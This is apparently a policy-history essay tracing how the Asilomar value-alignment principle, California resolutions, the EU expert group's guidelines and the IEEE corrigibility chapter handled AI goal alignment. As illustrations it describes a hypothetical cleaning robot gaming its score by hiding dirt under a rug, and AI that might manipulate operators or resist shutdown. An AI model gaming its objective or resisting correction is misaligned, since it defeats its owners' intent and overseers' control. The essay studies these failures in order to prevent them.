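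In its 2016 research plan, the American government called designing "value alignment into systems" an open research area, as GCRI (2022), an institute that studies catastrophic risks, later reminded the White House. Avin and Belfield had quoted an EU plan to support their advice on misuse. The American plan would have supported advice on alignment in the same way in 2019, but none of the five submissions quoted it.

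## What became of the Asilomar value alignment clause

In 2019 the AI-risk organisations did not ask governments to set a requirement for AI systems' goals, although they already had one in Principle 10 of the Asilomar Principles, a single sentence on value alignment published in January 2017. Thousands of people had signed the principles.

The value alignment clause, Principle 10, reached official texts by two routes. California's legislature endorsed it word for word in 2018, in a resolution with no legal force. In Europe, a committee of academics and industry experts merged it with 46 other principles under five headings. None of the headings had a place for a machine's own goals, and the clause disappeared. Its loose wording made the loss easy to miss. Nobody seems to have objected to the clause in either place.

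### One sentence among 23

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Under Principle 10, designers should build highly autonomous AI systems so that their "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they operate. This principle is in the ethics and values group, with privacy and shared prosperity, so an official could accept it without taking a view on superintelligence.

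Some of the other principles cover nearby ground:

- **Human values (11).** AI should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity.
- **Human control (16).** People should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, "to accomplish human-chosen objectives".
- **Capability caution (19).** Experts disagree about how capable AI can become, so nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limit.
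- **Recursive self-improvement (22).** Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures.

Principle 10 is the only one of the 23 that mentions a system's own goals. It is about whether the machine pursues its objective, while Principle 16 is about who chooses that objective.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed the participants before the conference and revised its list of principles. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on each version and kept the principles that at least 90% supported. This was a high threshold, although the institute had chosen the participants.

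By 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed the Asilomar principles. They included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. People signed the whole list, so a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory thought of any one principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the capability caution principle as written but disliked that it seemed to suggest superhuman AI might arrive soon. He was much more worried about job losses.

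Principle 10 is also worded loosely enough that people read it in different ways. Anca Dragan, who had worked on the off-switch game, explained it as a problem of goals. She said that robots will not revolt but will "optimize whatever we tell them to do", so people must tell them to optimise the right thing. Francesca Rossi of IBM called the principle the one "closest to my heart" and wanted to extend it to systems that only advise a person who makes the final decision. She had in mind a team in which the human can trust the machine to share their values.

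### A high standard with no way to check it

Principle 10 does badly on all four questions about regulatory readiness. It defines neither "highly autonomous" nor "human values", and Principle 2 treats the choice of values as a subject for research. A cleaning robot that works alone all day might count as highly autonomous, but a clean floor is not usually called a human value. A narrower sentence about what the robot's owner intended would clearly have covered this case.

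Principle 10 calls for designers to be able to assure a highly autonomous system's alignment throughout its operation, but in 2017 nobody could measure a trained system's goals. The safety principle calls for systems to be verifiably safe only "where applicable and feasible". Principle 10 has no such qualification, although it needed one more than the safety principle did. A regulator who applied it literally would probably have concluded that no highly autonomous system complied.

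The principle also leaves open who should check AI systems. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) complained that the two transparency principles were much too narrow because they covered only the causes of harm and decisions in court. As in his response to the White House report, he wanted openness about the purpose and means of advanced systems, which would have helped outsiders check them.

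All this would have made Principle 10 a poor regulation, but Principle 11 had much the same problem, because nobody could measure compatibility with "ideals of human dignity" either.

### A unanimous vote in Sacramento

In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California Assembly, introduced a resolution, ACR 215. According to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly adopted it on 25 June and the Senate did so on 30 August, by 39 votes to 0. The resolution's text, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reproduces the whole list and expresses support for it as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. A legislature had therefore endorsed a requirement on AI systems' goals almost four months before the EU experts published their draft.

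The endorsement had very little practical effect. A concurrent resolution needs the approval of both houses but not the governor's signature, and usually concerns the legislature's internal business, according to the California Legislative Counsel's *Glossary*. The California Supreme Court explained in 1984 that a statute declares law, while resolutions are used, among other things, to express the views of the body that passes them. ACR 215 therefore imposed no duties on developers and gave regulators no powers. Its only instruction was for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the author.

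Such resolutions are also common. *How Often Does the Legislature Express Its Opinion?* (Micheli, 2024) counts 286 Assembly concurrent resolutions in that two-year session. It gives designating a women's health month as its example of what a resolution can do.

The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies". In it, Kiley mentioned California's competitive edge, and Jessica Cussins of the institute mentioned trust, security and the common good, but nobody mentioned value alignment. Legislators voted on the 23 principles as a package, so none of them had to decide whether Principle 10 made sense.

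The vote is still some evidence against the view that politicians would have refused any text on alignment. The California legislators endorsed a list that refers to superintelligence and existential risk, and no one in the Senate voted against it. The evidence is weak because supporting the resolution required nothing of them. But the EU experts were also writing a voluntary document, so their position was closer to that of the legislators than to that of a regulator drafting binding rules.

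### The second resolution stops in the Senate

In June 2023 Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced ACR 96, a near-copy of the 2018 resolution. The Assembly passed it on 14 August by 74 votes to 0, with six members absent, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2023). It was on the consent calendar, a list of measures that nobody had opposed in committee.

Sources conflict on whether the resolution was enacted. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, gives 30 November 2024 as the date of enactment. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), from a Californian news organisation's legislative tracker, marks the resolution as failed. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) settles the matter with a list of official actions that ends on 23 August 2023, when the Senate referred the resolution to its Judiciary Committee, and shows no Senate vote.

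The legislature therefore never passed ACR 96. AGORA's date is probably a clerical error. California's regular sessions end at midnight on 30 November of every even-numbered year, and AGORA seems to list the day the resolution expired as the day it passed.

A resolution supporting a different list did get through. Open States' *SCR 17* (2023) shows that the Assembly approved it on the same day as ACR 96, and that it was complete nine days later. SCR 17 supported the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", whose five principles appear in an analysis by the California Assembly:

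- safe and effective systems;
- protection against algorithmic discrimination;
- data privacy;
- notice and explanation;
- human alternatives and fallback.

None of these principles is about a machine's goals. The legislature also committed itself to "examining and implementing" them, which is more than it had promised for the Asilomar principles. However, the difference in outcome may be mostly due to timing, because SCR 17 had passed the Senate in February, four months before Hoover introduced ACR 96.

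The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis for the committee's hearing on ACR 96, includes Hoover's description of the resolution as "including ethical principles such as safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability". Hoover did not mention value alignment, although it is one of the 23 principles. None of the 23 is titled fairness or accountability. Both were familiar terms in AI ethics by 2023, and Hoover seems to have assumed that any respectable list would contain them.

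The committee's staff wrote that the resolution did not specifically address the existential threat that AI company leaders had warned about that May. But Principle 21 calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". No organisation had registered support for the resolution, not even the one that had coordinated the principles.

### Forty-seven principles under five headings

The European route mattered more, because it led to the EU guidelines. It began with AI4People, a European initiative whose scientific committee of 12 experts was chaired by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford. The committee wanted to recommend policies without writing yet another list of principles. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, therefore combined six existing lists:

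- the Asilomar Principles;
- the Montreal Declaration, from a forum at the University of Montreal;
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE;
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission;
- the five principles suggested by the House of Lords committee;
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups.

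They drew 47 principles from the six lists and compared them with the four principles of bioethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. They found the fit surprisingly good but incomplete, so they added a fifth principle, explicability, which means that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for it.

*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) counts 47 principles, 18 of them from Asilomar, including Principle 10. Floridi and Cowls explain in a note that they left out Asilomar's five research principles, which they considered specific to the practicalities of developing AI. One of these was Principle 2, which includes the question of what values AI should be aligned with, so Principle 10 was the only Asilomar principle on alignment in the count.

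The table shows where the 18 went, judging by the phrases and examples that Floridi and colleagues used under each heading.

| Heading | Asilomar principles that can be traced to it |
|---|---|
| Beneficence | Common good (23) |
| Non-maleficence | Personal privacy (12), AI arms race (18), capability caution (19), recursive self-improvement (22) |
| Autonomy | Human control (16) |
| Justice | Shared benefit (14), shared prosperity (15) |
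| Explicability | Failure transparency (7), judicial transparency (8) |
| No clear heading | Safety (6), responsibility (9), value alignment (10), human values (11), liberty and privacy (13), non-subversion (17), importance (20), risks (21) |

It is fairly clear where ten of the 18 clauses ended up, and liberty and privacy probably ended up in the same place as personal privacy. Several others, including value alignment and even safety, have no clear place, so the committee did not single out alignment for exclusion.

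Floridi and colleagues nonetheless claimed that their five principles "capture the meaning of each of the 47 principles". If so, value alignment must belong under one of the five, but they did not record which. A table in the follow-up paper marks which of the five appear in each list, and Asilomar has all five. This does not show that the five cover every Asilomar principle, because five of Asilomar's 18 principles could account for all the marks even if the other 13 fit under none of the headings.

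*AI4People* does use the words "alignment" and "misaligned" elsewhere, but it applies them to people. It recommends that the public help decide which tasks to keep away from AI, "to ensure alignment with societal values", and lists "misaligned incentives" among the reasons that people might overuse or misuse AI.

### From five headings to the EU draft

*AI4People* came out on 26 November 2018, and the EU experts published their draft 22 days later, containing the same five principles. According to Floridi and Cowls, the EU guidelines "largely adopted" the framework and then influenced the OECD's principles. Floridi had chaired AI4People, so he had an interest in saying this, but he was also one of the 52 EU experts, as he disclosed. His two roles help explain how the framework spread so quickly.

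The experts then had to turn the principles into requirements. Somebody had to separately reintroduce anything not covered by the five headings. Value alignment reappeared by name in the draft, but only in the footnote about self-improving AI.

China's Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 say that AI research and development should conform to human values. This resembles Principle 10, but it applies to developers' work rather than to the goals of the finished system. The phrase "human values" is also so common that the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing.

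### Too vague, or nowhere to put it

Vagueness does not seem to explain why Principle 10 disappeared. The merger kept vague principles such as the "common good" and Montreal's "well-being of all sentient creatures". Vague principles should also be easier than precise ones to fit under the broad headings that a merger uses.

The clause's vagueness probably did damage in another way. A reader can take "align with human values" to mean little more than that AI should be good for people, so the committee could have classified the clause under beneficence and missed its reference to "goals".

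The other explanation is that a machine's own goals did not fit under any of the bioethics headings. In medicine, the four principles guide how doctors treat patients, and a treatment has no goals. Floridi and colleagues asked whether people are the patient who receives AI, the doctor who prescribes it, or both, and in each case AI is the treatment.

The headings miss much of what is wrong with the cleaning robot. Its owner freely chose to delegate the cleaning and can take the job back at any time, which satisfies autonomy. Justice hardly applies. The robot fails on beneficence because the floor is dirty, but a robot with a flat battery would fail in the same way. Explicability helps somewhat more, since a good account of how the robot works might include the camera score, but somebody would still have to ask whether that score was the right one.

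Non-maleficence comes closest to the value alignment clause. Floridi and colleagues included harm from "the unpredicted behaviour of machines", and noticed that the six lists left it unclear whether to guard against "Frankenstein or his monster". They saw no need to choose, because the point was to prevent harm from either. That is reasonable as an ethical principle, but the two dangers need different precautions. Rules about people can address a careless or malicious maker, but somebody has to examine what the machine is pursuing to guard against a wrong goal.

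Floridi and Cowls were also wary of treating machines as if they had minds. They wrote that a dishwasher needs no intelligence to clean dishes as well as a person does, and that believing a machine is really thinking "smacks of superstition". They preferred to describe AI as "smart agency on tap". This is a sensible defence against science fiction, but it can also hide the problem of goals. The cleaning robot has no mind either, but unlike a dishwasher, it can search for ways to raise its score.

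A good objection to blaming the headings is that the committee added a fifth when four were not enough, and could have added a sixth. However, all six lists had something on explicability, whereas none of the passages that Floridi and colleagues quote from the other five lists is about a machine's own goals. A synthesis favours what its sources share, so even a perfectly clear sentence would have been at a disadvantage if only Asilomar had it. The synthesis did mention two other Asilomar ideas, capability caution and recursive self-improvement, but only as examples of harm to avoid.

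The committee knew about Principle 10. Rossi, a member and co-author, had called it the principle closest to her heart. She may have thought that the five headings covered it, which would make sense on her reading, since a person who can trust a machine's advice keeps control of the decision. There is no record of whether she raised the matter.

The missing category therefore explains more than the vagueness does, but both contributed. If Principle 10 had required a system to pursue the goals that the people it serves intend, it would not have fit easily under any of the five headings, and someone on the committee might have noticed that a category was missing.

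## The dispute over general AI inside the EU expert group

Value alignment appeared in the EU experts' draft of December 2018, but only in a footnote about machines that redesign themselves. The experts argued about general AI until the last hour of their last meeting, and the footnote's warning is missing from the final guidelines of April 2019. This is the best-documented case of people encountering the idea of alignment while writing an official list.

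The experts seem to have objected more to a forecast than to alignment. The footnote tied alignment to a kind of machine that many people thought unrealistic, so when the group would not endorse the machine, it dropped alignment too. Another passage in the draft came much closer to goal alignment and made no forecast. The experts shortened it until it no longer covered the cleaning robot, and no account of the drafting mentions a dispute over it.

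### Fifty-two experts and nine months

The Commission advertised for experts in March 2018, and the group first met on 28 June. It had to write ethics guidelines and a separate report with policy and investment recommendations. A full draft of the guidelines was due by the end of the year, and the final version three months later. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes that this timetable drew heavy criticism, including from the group's own members. Another Commission group, on digital technology and jobs, also had nine months but only nine members.

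The expert group's 52 members came from 28 countries and included philosophers, lawyers and engineers from universities, people from consumer groups and trade unions, and representatives of industry. Access Now, a digital rights group with a member among the 52, objected in *Algorithmic accountability* that the Commission had given business a majority of the seats and civil society only a handful.

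The experts met nine times. They had to learn each other's vocabulary, since even "bias" means different things to computer scientists and ethicists. Their rules allowed a vote only if they failed to reach consensus.

Consensus is hard to reach in a group of 52 people. If each person independently has a 5% chance of strongly objecting to a paragraph, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95⁵², or about 7%. The group could outvote an objector, but with a deadline in March, the easiest way to end an argument was to make the disputed paragraph shorter and vaguer.

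Any member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. A note on the first page of the guidelines says instead that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them.

### The member from the AI-risk world

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and CSER, was the expert with the closest ties to alignment research. Neither Smuha's account nor CSER's announcement of the guidelines records what he argued in the meetings.

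His general views are easier to find. In Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019), an interview from three months after the guidelines came out, Tallinn said that AI might become dangerous before it was fully general, since a system that could intercept and rewrite people's emails might do enormous damage.

He also thought the problem was already appearing in ordinary products. His example, taken from a draft of Stuart Russell's new book, was Facebook, whose software seemed to be making people more radical because radicalised people click on more advertising. "The AI is optimizing the viewers," he said. The cleaning robot does something similar when it moves the rug, raising its score by changing something its makers never meant it to touch.

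So the group had a member who could explain misaligned goals with a product most of the others had probably used. Another of the 52 members, Francesca Rossi of IBM, had called the Asilomar value alignment clause the one closest to her heart. If either of them proposed a requirement on goals for present-day systems, the published text does not reflect it.

Tallinn may not have wanted a clause on general AI. He told Palladium that algorithms were very hard to regulate, and that governments should prepare to control large concentrations of computing power, which they could spot by satellite. Given those priorities, he might have seen little point in a clause that no inspector could enforce. But he might equally have argued for one and lost.

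### Three distant machines in one paragraph

Section 5 of the draft listed five "critical concerns", including autonomous weapons, under a notice that the members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence disagreed about them. The last, section 5.5, was called "Potential longer-term concerns". It had its own notice, in which the group described the sub-section as "highly controversial".

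The experts called the concerns speculative by nature and gave three examples, each explained in a footnote:

- Artificial consciousness would mean machines with experiences of their own. The worry was mostly about harm to the machines, which might suffer on a large scale or come to deserve rights. The experts added that laboratories in France, Japan and the United States were already trying to build such systems.
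- Artificial moral agents would reach their own moral judgements and act on them, which could make it hard to keep people responsible for the results.
- Self-improving general AI would develop a more powerful successor without supervision, and the successor might do the same. Such a system "might lose alignment with human values".

These examples have little in common except that none of them existed. A person can think it absurd to worry about the feelings of software and still want software to do what its owner intends. But because the guidelines put the examples in one paragraph, anyone who wanted the first removed had a reason to attack the whole paragraph, and anyone who wanted to keep the third had to defend it alongside the others.

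The third footnote was also a strange place to introduce alignment, because it described a form of misalignment that no product in 2018 could have. The experts supposed that the designers had worked out the right values and "carefully implemented them", and that the machine then lost those values as it rebuilt itself. The cleaning robot's makers went wrong much earlier, when they chose the score. The experts acknowledged that the problem they described did "not yet apply to current AI systems".

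How the experts saw current systems explains why. The same sub-section opened with the claim that engineers "precisely specify" an AI system's targets. In the companion document on the definition of AI, which the European Commission published with the final guidelines, the experts explained that today's systems receive their goals from people and do not set their own. The cleaning robot also receives its goal from a person, but that doesn't help its owner. Someone who thinks of a goal as something people give a machine will tend to assume that things can go wrong only if the machine later picks a different goal, which does sound like science fiction.

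### The last hour of the last meeting

According to Smuha, the experts discussed the risks of general AI and artificial moral agents more than any other point. They debated the subject until the last hour of the last meeting, on 19 March 2019. The public consultation had not helped, because the commenters were divided in much the same way.

According to Smuha, most members accepted that somebody should assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether general AI and moral agents counted as such risks. She also reports that on the most controversial points, including general AI, members' disagreements often did not follow stakeholder groups, such as companies and campaigners.

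She ran the process, so she had some reason to present it kindly. But she describes an argument that lasted until the final hour and a deadline that the group's own members disliked, and neither flatters the organisers. Her evidence on the split is also the best available, because she watched both sides.

This is evidence against the simple story that industry removed an inconvenient safety requirement. A company researcher may worry a good deal about general AI, and a law professor may think it a distraction from harms that people already suffer. Smuha does not mention any argument over whether ordinary AI systems should have the right goals. If there was one, it mattered less to her than the argument about general AI, which nobody had built.

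### What the experts kept

The table follows the passages in the draft that deal with goals, long-term risk or systems behaving "as intended".

| Draft, December 2018 | What the experts did with it by April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Current AI needs engineers to specify its targets precisely | Kept |
| Long-term concerns are speculative; their probability may be very low and the harm very high | Shortened: people can hypothesise about such concerns, which are uncertain but high in impact |
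| Three named scenarios, each with a footnote explaining it | Moved to one footnote, with superintelligence and "transformative AI" added, and a remark that many people think all of these unrealistic |
| Self-improving general AI might lose alignment with human values | Cut |
| Conscious machines might suffer | Cut |
| Invest in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks | Replaced with a call for regular assessments |
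| The members disagree about this sub-section | Cut |
| Systems must behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser | Cut |
| More autonomy requires more testing and stricter governance | Reworded: less human oversight requires them |
| Testing should ensure that a system behaves as intended throughout its life | Kept, with red teams and rewards for finding bugs among the suggested methods |
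| A safe system does what it is supposed to do | Kept, with a new call for safety measures in advance where the risks are particularly high |
| Systems that help a user should promote the user's own preferences | Shortened: systems should support choices that fit the user's goals |

The first half of the table closely matches Smuha's description. The members agreed that long-term risks deserved assessment, so the final text recommends assessing them. They disagreed about the examples, so the examples went into a footnote that says some people take them seriously and many do not. The warning about alignment had explained one of those examples, so it was unlikely to be kept once the example itself was in a footnote.

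The experts also moved the list of critical concerns from the first chapter, where the draft had placed it with the ethical principles, to the end of the final version, after a list of good things AI might do. The list still mattered, because in June 2019 the same group recommended that the EU explore binding rules on the critical concerns. A problem described there in plain terms therefore had a chance of being addressed in law, but the phrase "unknown unknowns" gave legislators little to base a rule on.

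"Transformative AI" was a term used by people working on AI risk. Tallinn credited it to Open Philanthropy when he talked to Palladium, and used it to argue that AI could be dangerous without being fully general. Its use in the footnote suggests that someone who knew this literature was still editing in March. By then, though, the term was one item in a list of things many people did not believe in.

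People worried about advanced AI got more of what they wanted in the guidelines' section on ordinary safety. The experts added that the safety measures a system needs depend on its capabilities, and that developers should work out and test those measures in advance if they can foresee particularly high risks. Both additions would suit a powerful future system. The experts also named red teams, which Avin and Belfield had recommended from Cambridge, whereas the draft had mentioned only adversarial tests. The experts could make these changes without taking a position on whether or when general AI would arrive.

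### The passage nobody fought over

The last row of the table may be the most important. Under respect for human autonomy, the draft said that systems "tasked to help the user" must support the user's own preferences, and that the user's wellbeing, as the user defines it, should be central to how the system works.

This is nearly goal alignment. It specifies whose intentions count, applies to products on sale in 2018, and covers the cleaning robot, whose owner would define a good result as a clean floor. The experts' examples were recommender systems, search engines, navigation and personal assistants, and they worried about software that nudges people toward choices they would not otherwise make. They do not seem to have thought of this as alignment, and no alignment researcher is known to have pointed out the connection to them.

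Under the final guidelines, AI systems should help people make better and more informed choices "in accordance with their goals". The user's autonomy is still central, but the text is now about decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. A robot that cleans while its owner is at work isn't helping anyone choose, so it could comply with the final wording without cleaning up the crumbs.

The experts probably made the change for reasons unrelated to alignment, since they were merging this requirement into a new one on human agency and oversight and rewrote much of both. There would also have been good reasons to object to the old wording. People's stated preferences can harm other people, and a bank's credit-scoring system helps the bank, so "the user" might mean the bank rather than the applicant. Still, a respondent in January 2019 who wanted the EU to say something about goals could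 easily have asked the experts to keep that sentence.

### When the feedback becomes sparser

The draft's other sentence that resembles alignment research is about sparse feedback. Suppose a person rates the cleaning robot's work after every room while it is learning, but perhaps only once a month when it is cleaning an empty office at night. The developers need to know that it will keep cleaning as that person wanted and not drift toward whatever is easiest. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

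The draft's wording closely matches Bostrom's 2016 submission to the White House. Tallinn knew the Oxford researchers well, and Avin and Belfield were advising the group, so any of the three could have brought the phrase to Brussels.

But the resemblance does not prove that the sentence came from Bostrom. "Sparse" is the usual word for rewards that come rarely in reinforcement learning, and engineers often say "as intended". The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence used "as intended" again a few pages later, about testing. An expert in machine learning could have written the sentence without having read Bostrom. The overlap suggests a link only because the two phrases appear together.

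The final text omits the sentence and changes the one next to it. The draft called for more testing as a system gains autonomy, while the final version calls for more testing and stricter governance the less oversight a person can exercise. This keeps part of the omitted sentence's idea, that an unwatched system needs extra care, but it puts a duty on the developer, whereas the omitted sentence described how the system itself should behave.

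This cut doesn't fit well with the view that the experts objected only to forecasts, since sparse feedback was a practical problem in 2018. But the sentence came without an example or a definition, and few readers would have known what a feedback signal was. An editor trying to merge ten requirements into seven would have been tempted to drop it for that reason alone.

### Metzinger's complaint

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind and a member of the group, thought the process had gone badly wrong. According to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote in a newspaper article on the day the guidelines came out that they were "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and ignored long-term risks. He described the idea of trustworthy AI as a way of developing markets, with ethics debates as decoration.

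Times Higher Education reported that he told a conference the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" but also the best of their kind in the world.

Metzinger's most specific charge concerned the "red lines", a list of things Europe should never do with AI, which he and a colleague had spent months on. The list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. By his account, industry representatives and other members who wanted a more positive vision insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The group deleted some of the entries, weakened the rest and called them "critical concerns".

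A ban on AI that people can't control is much closer to what alignment researchers wanted than a footnote about self-improvement. If Metzinger is right, the group rejected something like a requirement for controllable systems, partly under pressure from business. But he reports that members objected to having any prohibitions at all. The same members would presumably have resisted a much less exotic ban, whereas a list of desirable properties doesn't ban anything.

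His account and Smuha's differ over who had the power. Smuha argues that because the group worked by consensus, no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. This holds for adding text, but a determined minority can still use a consensus rule to get text cut or weakened, which Metzinger said happened to the red lines. Both accounts could also be accurate, if the members divided by commercial interest over the red lines and in quite different ways over general AI.

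Häggström, a Swedish mathematician outside the group who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he and Metzinger had worked together on some late passages, none of which were included. He did not say what the passages were about, but he quoted Metzinger's judgement that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

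The paragraph still exists, so "emptied" is more accurate than "destroyed". Metzinger's long-term concerns also differed somewhat from those of the alignment researchers. The draft cites his work on virtual reality and robots, and its footnote on machines that suffer reflects a subject he has written about for years. The argument he lost over long-term risk was only partly about whether machines would have the right goals.

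### The forecast and the property

The evidence is consistent with two readings. The drafters may have considered alignment and rejected it. Or they may have encountered it only as a claim about machines in the distant future, and when they declined to make that claim, they also left out alignment, a property that didn't depend on the claim.

The first reading has real support. The experts cut the footnote, the sentence on sparse feedback and most of the passage on users' preferences, but nothing comparable on fairness or privacy. They also kept the statement that engineers precisely specify an AI system's targets, although the public had six weeks to comment on it and the 52 experts had much longer. To an alignment researcher, that statement is the most obviously mistaken sentence in the sub-section.

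The second explanation fits what is known about the dispute. Smuha says that the members disagreed over whether general AI was a risk, and the final footnote records that disagreement almost word for word. The experts were willing to write in several places that systems should behave as intended, and they strengthened the section on safety. People determined to keep alignment out would not have done that. However, "as intended" has the same weakness as "supposed to", because it may refer only to the specification.

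The second reading is better, but it still leaves both the drafters and the researchers with some blame. The drafters wrote the footnote as well as deleting it, and they chose to place misalignment in the far future even though the American government had already published a one-sentence description of it as an ordinary programming problem. The researchers could have used the consultation to distinguish the cleaning robot from the self-improving machine, which would have given both sides something they could sign.

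Later events suggest that the forecast was the main obstacle. In the AI Act of 2024, EU legislators mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. This wording appears only in a recital, the part of an EU law that explains its reasons, and is no easier to measure than the footnote was. But the legislators were writing about models that people were already using, so they could mention alignment without first settling an argument about the future. The following year, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it within a year.

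## Alignment researchers in standards work

A technical standard has to be more exact than an ethical guideline, because engineers need to know what to build to comply with it and inspectors need to know what to test. If alignment researchers had nothing that drafters could use, that should be clearest in standards work.

In December 2016, two years before the EU draft, a committee led by people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended that AI systems be corrigible, in a document published by a large engineering association. The recommendation was clear enough to copy into a list of principles, but it was not a standard because it didn't include a way to test whether a system met it. Few researchers went on to do the slower committee work of devising a test.

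### A committee of their own

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which has over 400,000 members, writes technical standards, including the ones for Wi-Fi. In its 2016 draft for public discussion, *Ethically Aligned Design*, committees of volunteers set out issues and "candidate recommendations" for AI. One of the draft's eight chapters covers the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence.

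Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, and Richard Mallah, who directed FLI's AI projects, chaired the committee that wrote this chapter. The other members were Paul Christiano, who soon afterwards led the work on learning from human comparisons; Carrick Flynn of FHI; and the computer scientists Bart Selman and Roman Yampolskiy. More researchers from Oxford and Cambridge worked on the chapter at a meeting in The Hague.

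The committee began with the fault behind the cleaning robot, an objective that engineers have specified wrongly or imprecisely, and warned that such faults become more dangerous as systems become more capable. It asked all AI research teams to pursue five goals:

1. Contribute to research on practical safety problems, such as those Amodei and colleagues had described.
2. Make systems' reasoning understandable to the people who operate them.
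3. Build secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe.
4. Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile or unfamiliar inputs, or when their abilities grow unexpectedly.
5. Ensure that systems are corrigible.

The committee explained that, under the fifth goal, systems should be "amenable to shutdown and modification by the operators" and should help with both, or at least not resist. Microsoft's 2026 draft code contains a similar duty.

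The committee cited Soares and colleagues for its definition of corrigibility, but they had reported that they could not yet build a corrigible system. The committee therefore presented corrigibility as a goal for teams to work towards. This is reasonable for a principle but would make a weak standard, because a team that tried and failed would still comply.

### Safe by design

The committee also wanted developers to think about safety early, and gave the C programming language as an example of why. C's designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording the text's length at the start, which saved memory. A program that doesn't check the length can write past the space set aside for the text, and attackers still exploit this mistake. The committee feared that AI developers would similarly choose convenient methods and later find the resulting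 systems hard to align.

It therefore recommended systems that are "safe by design", meaning that they should not need the extra precautions if everything goes to plan. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators would not meet this condition, even if its makers had blocked every way it could do so.

The committee's most practical recommendation was that organisations building very capable, autonomous systems set up review boards. Each organisation would appoint impartial experts to follow every project from the start, and would decide in advance which events require a special review. The committee's examples were a system dramatically outperforming expectations, improving itself rapidly or showing a failure of corrigibility.

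The first of these triggers could have caught the cleaning robot. Suppose its makers expect it to remove about 90% of the dirt its camera can see, and one week it removes all of it. A trigger set at, say, 98% would have required somebody to find out why, and that person would probably have looked under the rug. An outsider could check that the board existed, had set its triggers and had met when one occurred, without anyone having to measure the robot's goals.

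Less than a year after helping to write these recommendations, Flynn warned others against proposing concrete policy prematurely. The two positions are compatible, since the committee was advising AI researchers, not asking governments for laws. But Flynn's contribution shows that even a cautious member of the field could help to write specific text.

### A separate chapter, and a list without it

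Another IEEE committee wrote the document's general principles, meant to apply to all AI systems. In 2016 there were four: human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. None was about a system's goals, although Huw Price, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin of Cambridge were on the committee.

Other drafters borrowed from the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, but its sentence on corrigibility was in a different chapter. Floridi and colleagues took only the general principles when they merged six lists into the five headings that the EU experts later used, so that sentence was not among the 47 principles they sorted.

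Alignment researchers had their own chapter, so they could write what they wanted. The separate chapter probably also made it easier for everyone else to treat misaligned goals as a problem for AGI, much as the EU experts did with their footnote.

A third committee came closer to treating alignment as a property of ordinary products. It worked on building a community's norms into AI systems, and listed "third-party evaluation" of a system's value alignment among the problems. This is the fourth question about regulatory readiness, whether someone other than the maker can check. The committee's members included Bourgon, Jaan Tallinn and Francesca Rossi, so at least two of the 52 EU experts, Tallinn and Rossi, had already served on a committee that was considering this question.

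### Missing "for timing reasons"

The IEEE published a second version in December 2017 and again asked for comments. *EADv2 Feedback* contains replies from Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than a dozen groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. MIRI, FHI, FLI and CSER are not on the list of respondents, though people from all four had already helped with the document.

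One of the most useful replies came from Emil Vlad, an engineer who wanted AI to follow the safety practices of existing automated systems. Vlad suggested, as a general principle, that users should be able to override a system manually wherever possible. This idea is close to corrigibility, but Vlad drew it from ordinary engineering. Vlad also pointed out that stopping is not always safe, since an aircraft's flight management system has to keep working in some back-up mode. Anyone drafting a shutdown standard would have needed to address that objection.

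Vlad wanted AI to be as ethically neutral as a knife, with users choosing its values. An alignment researcher in the discussion could have explained that an AI system, unlike a knife, can search for ways to raise a score.

The first full edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, does not include the chapter on AGI. According to the acknowledgements, the IEEE left out three chapters "for timing reasons" and might publish them once they had passed review. The other two were on autonomous weapons and extended reality, which includes virtual reality.

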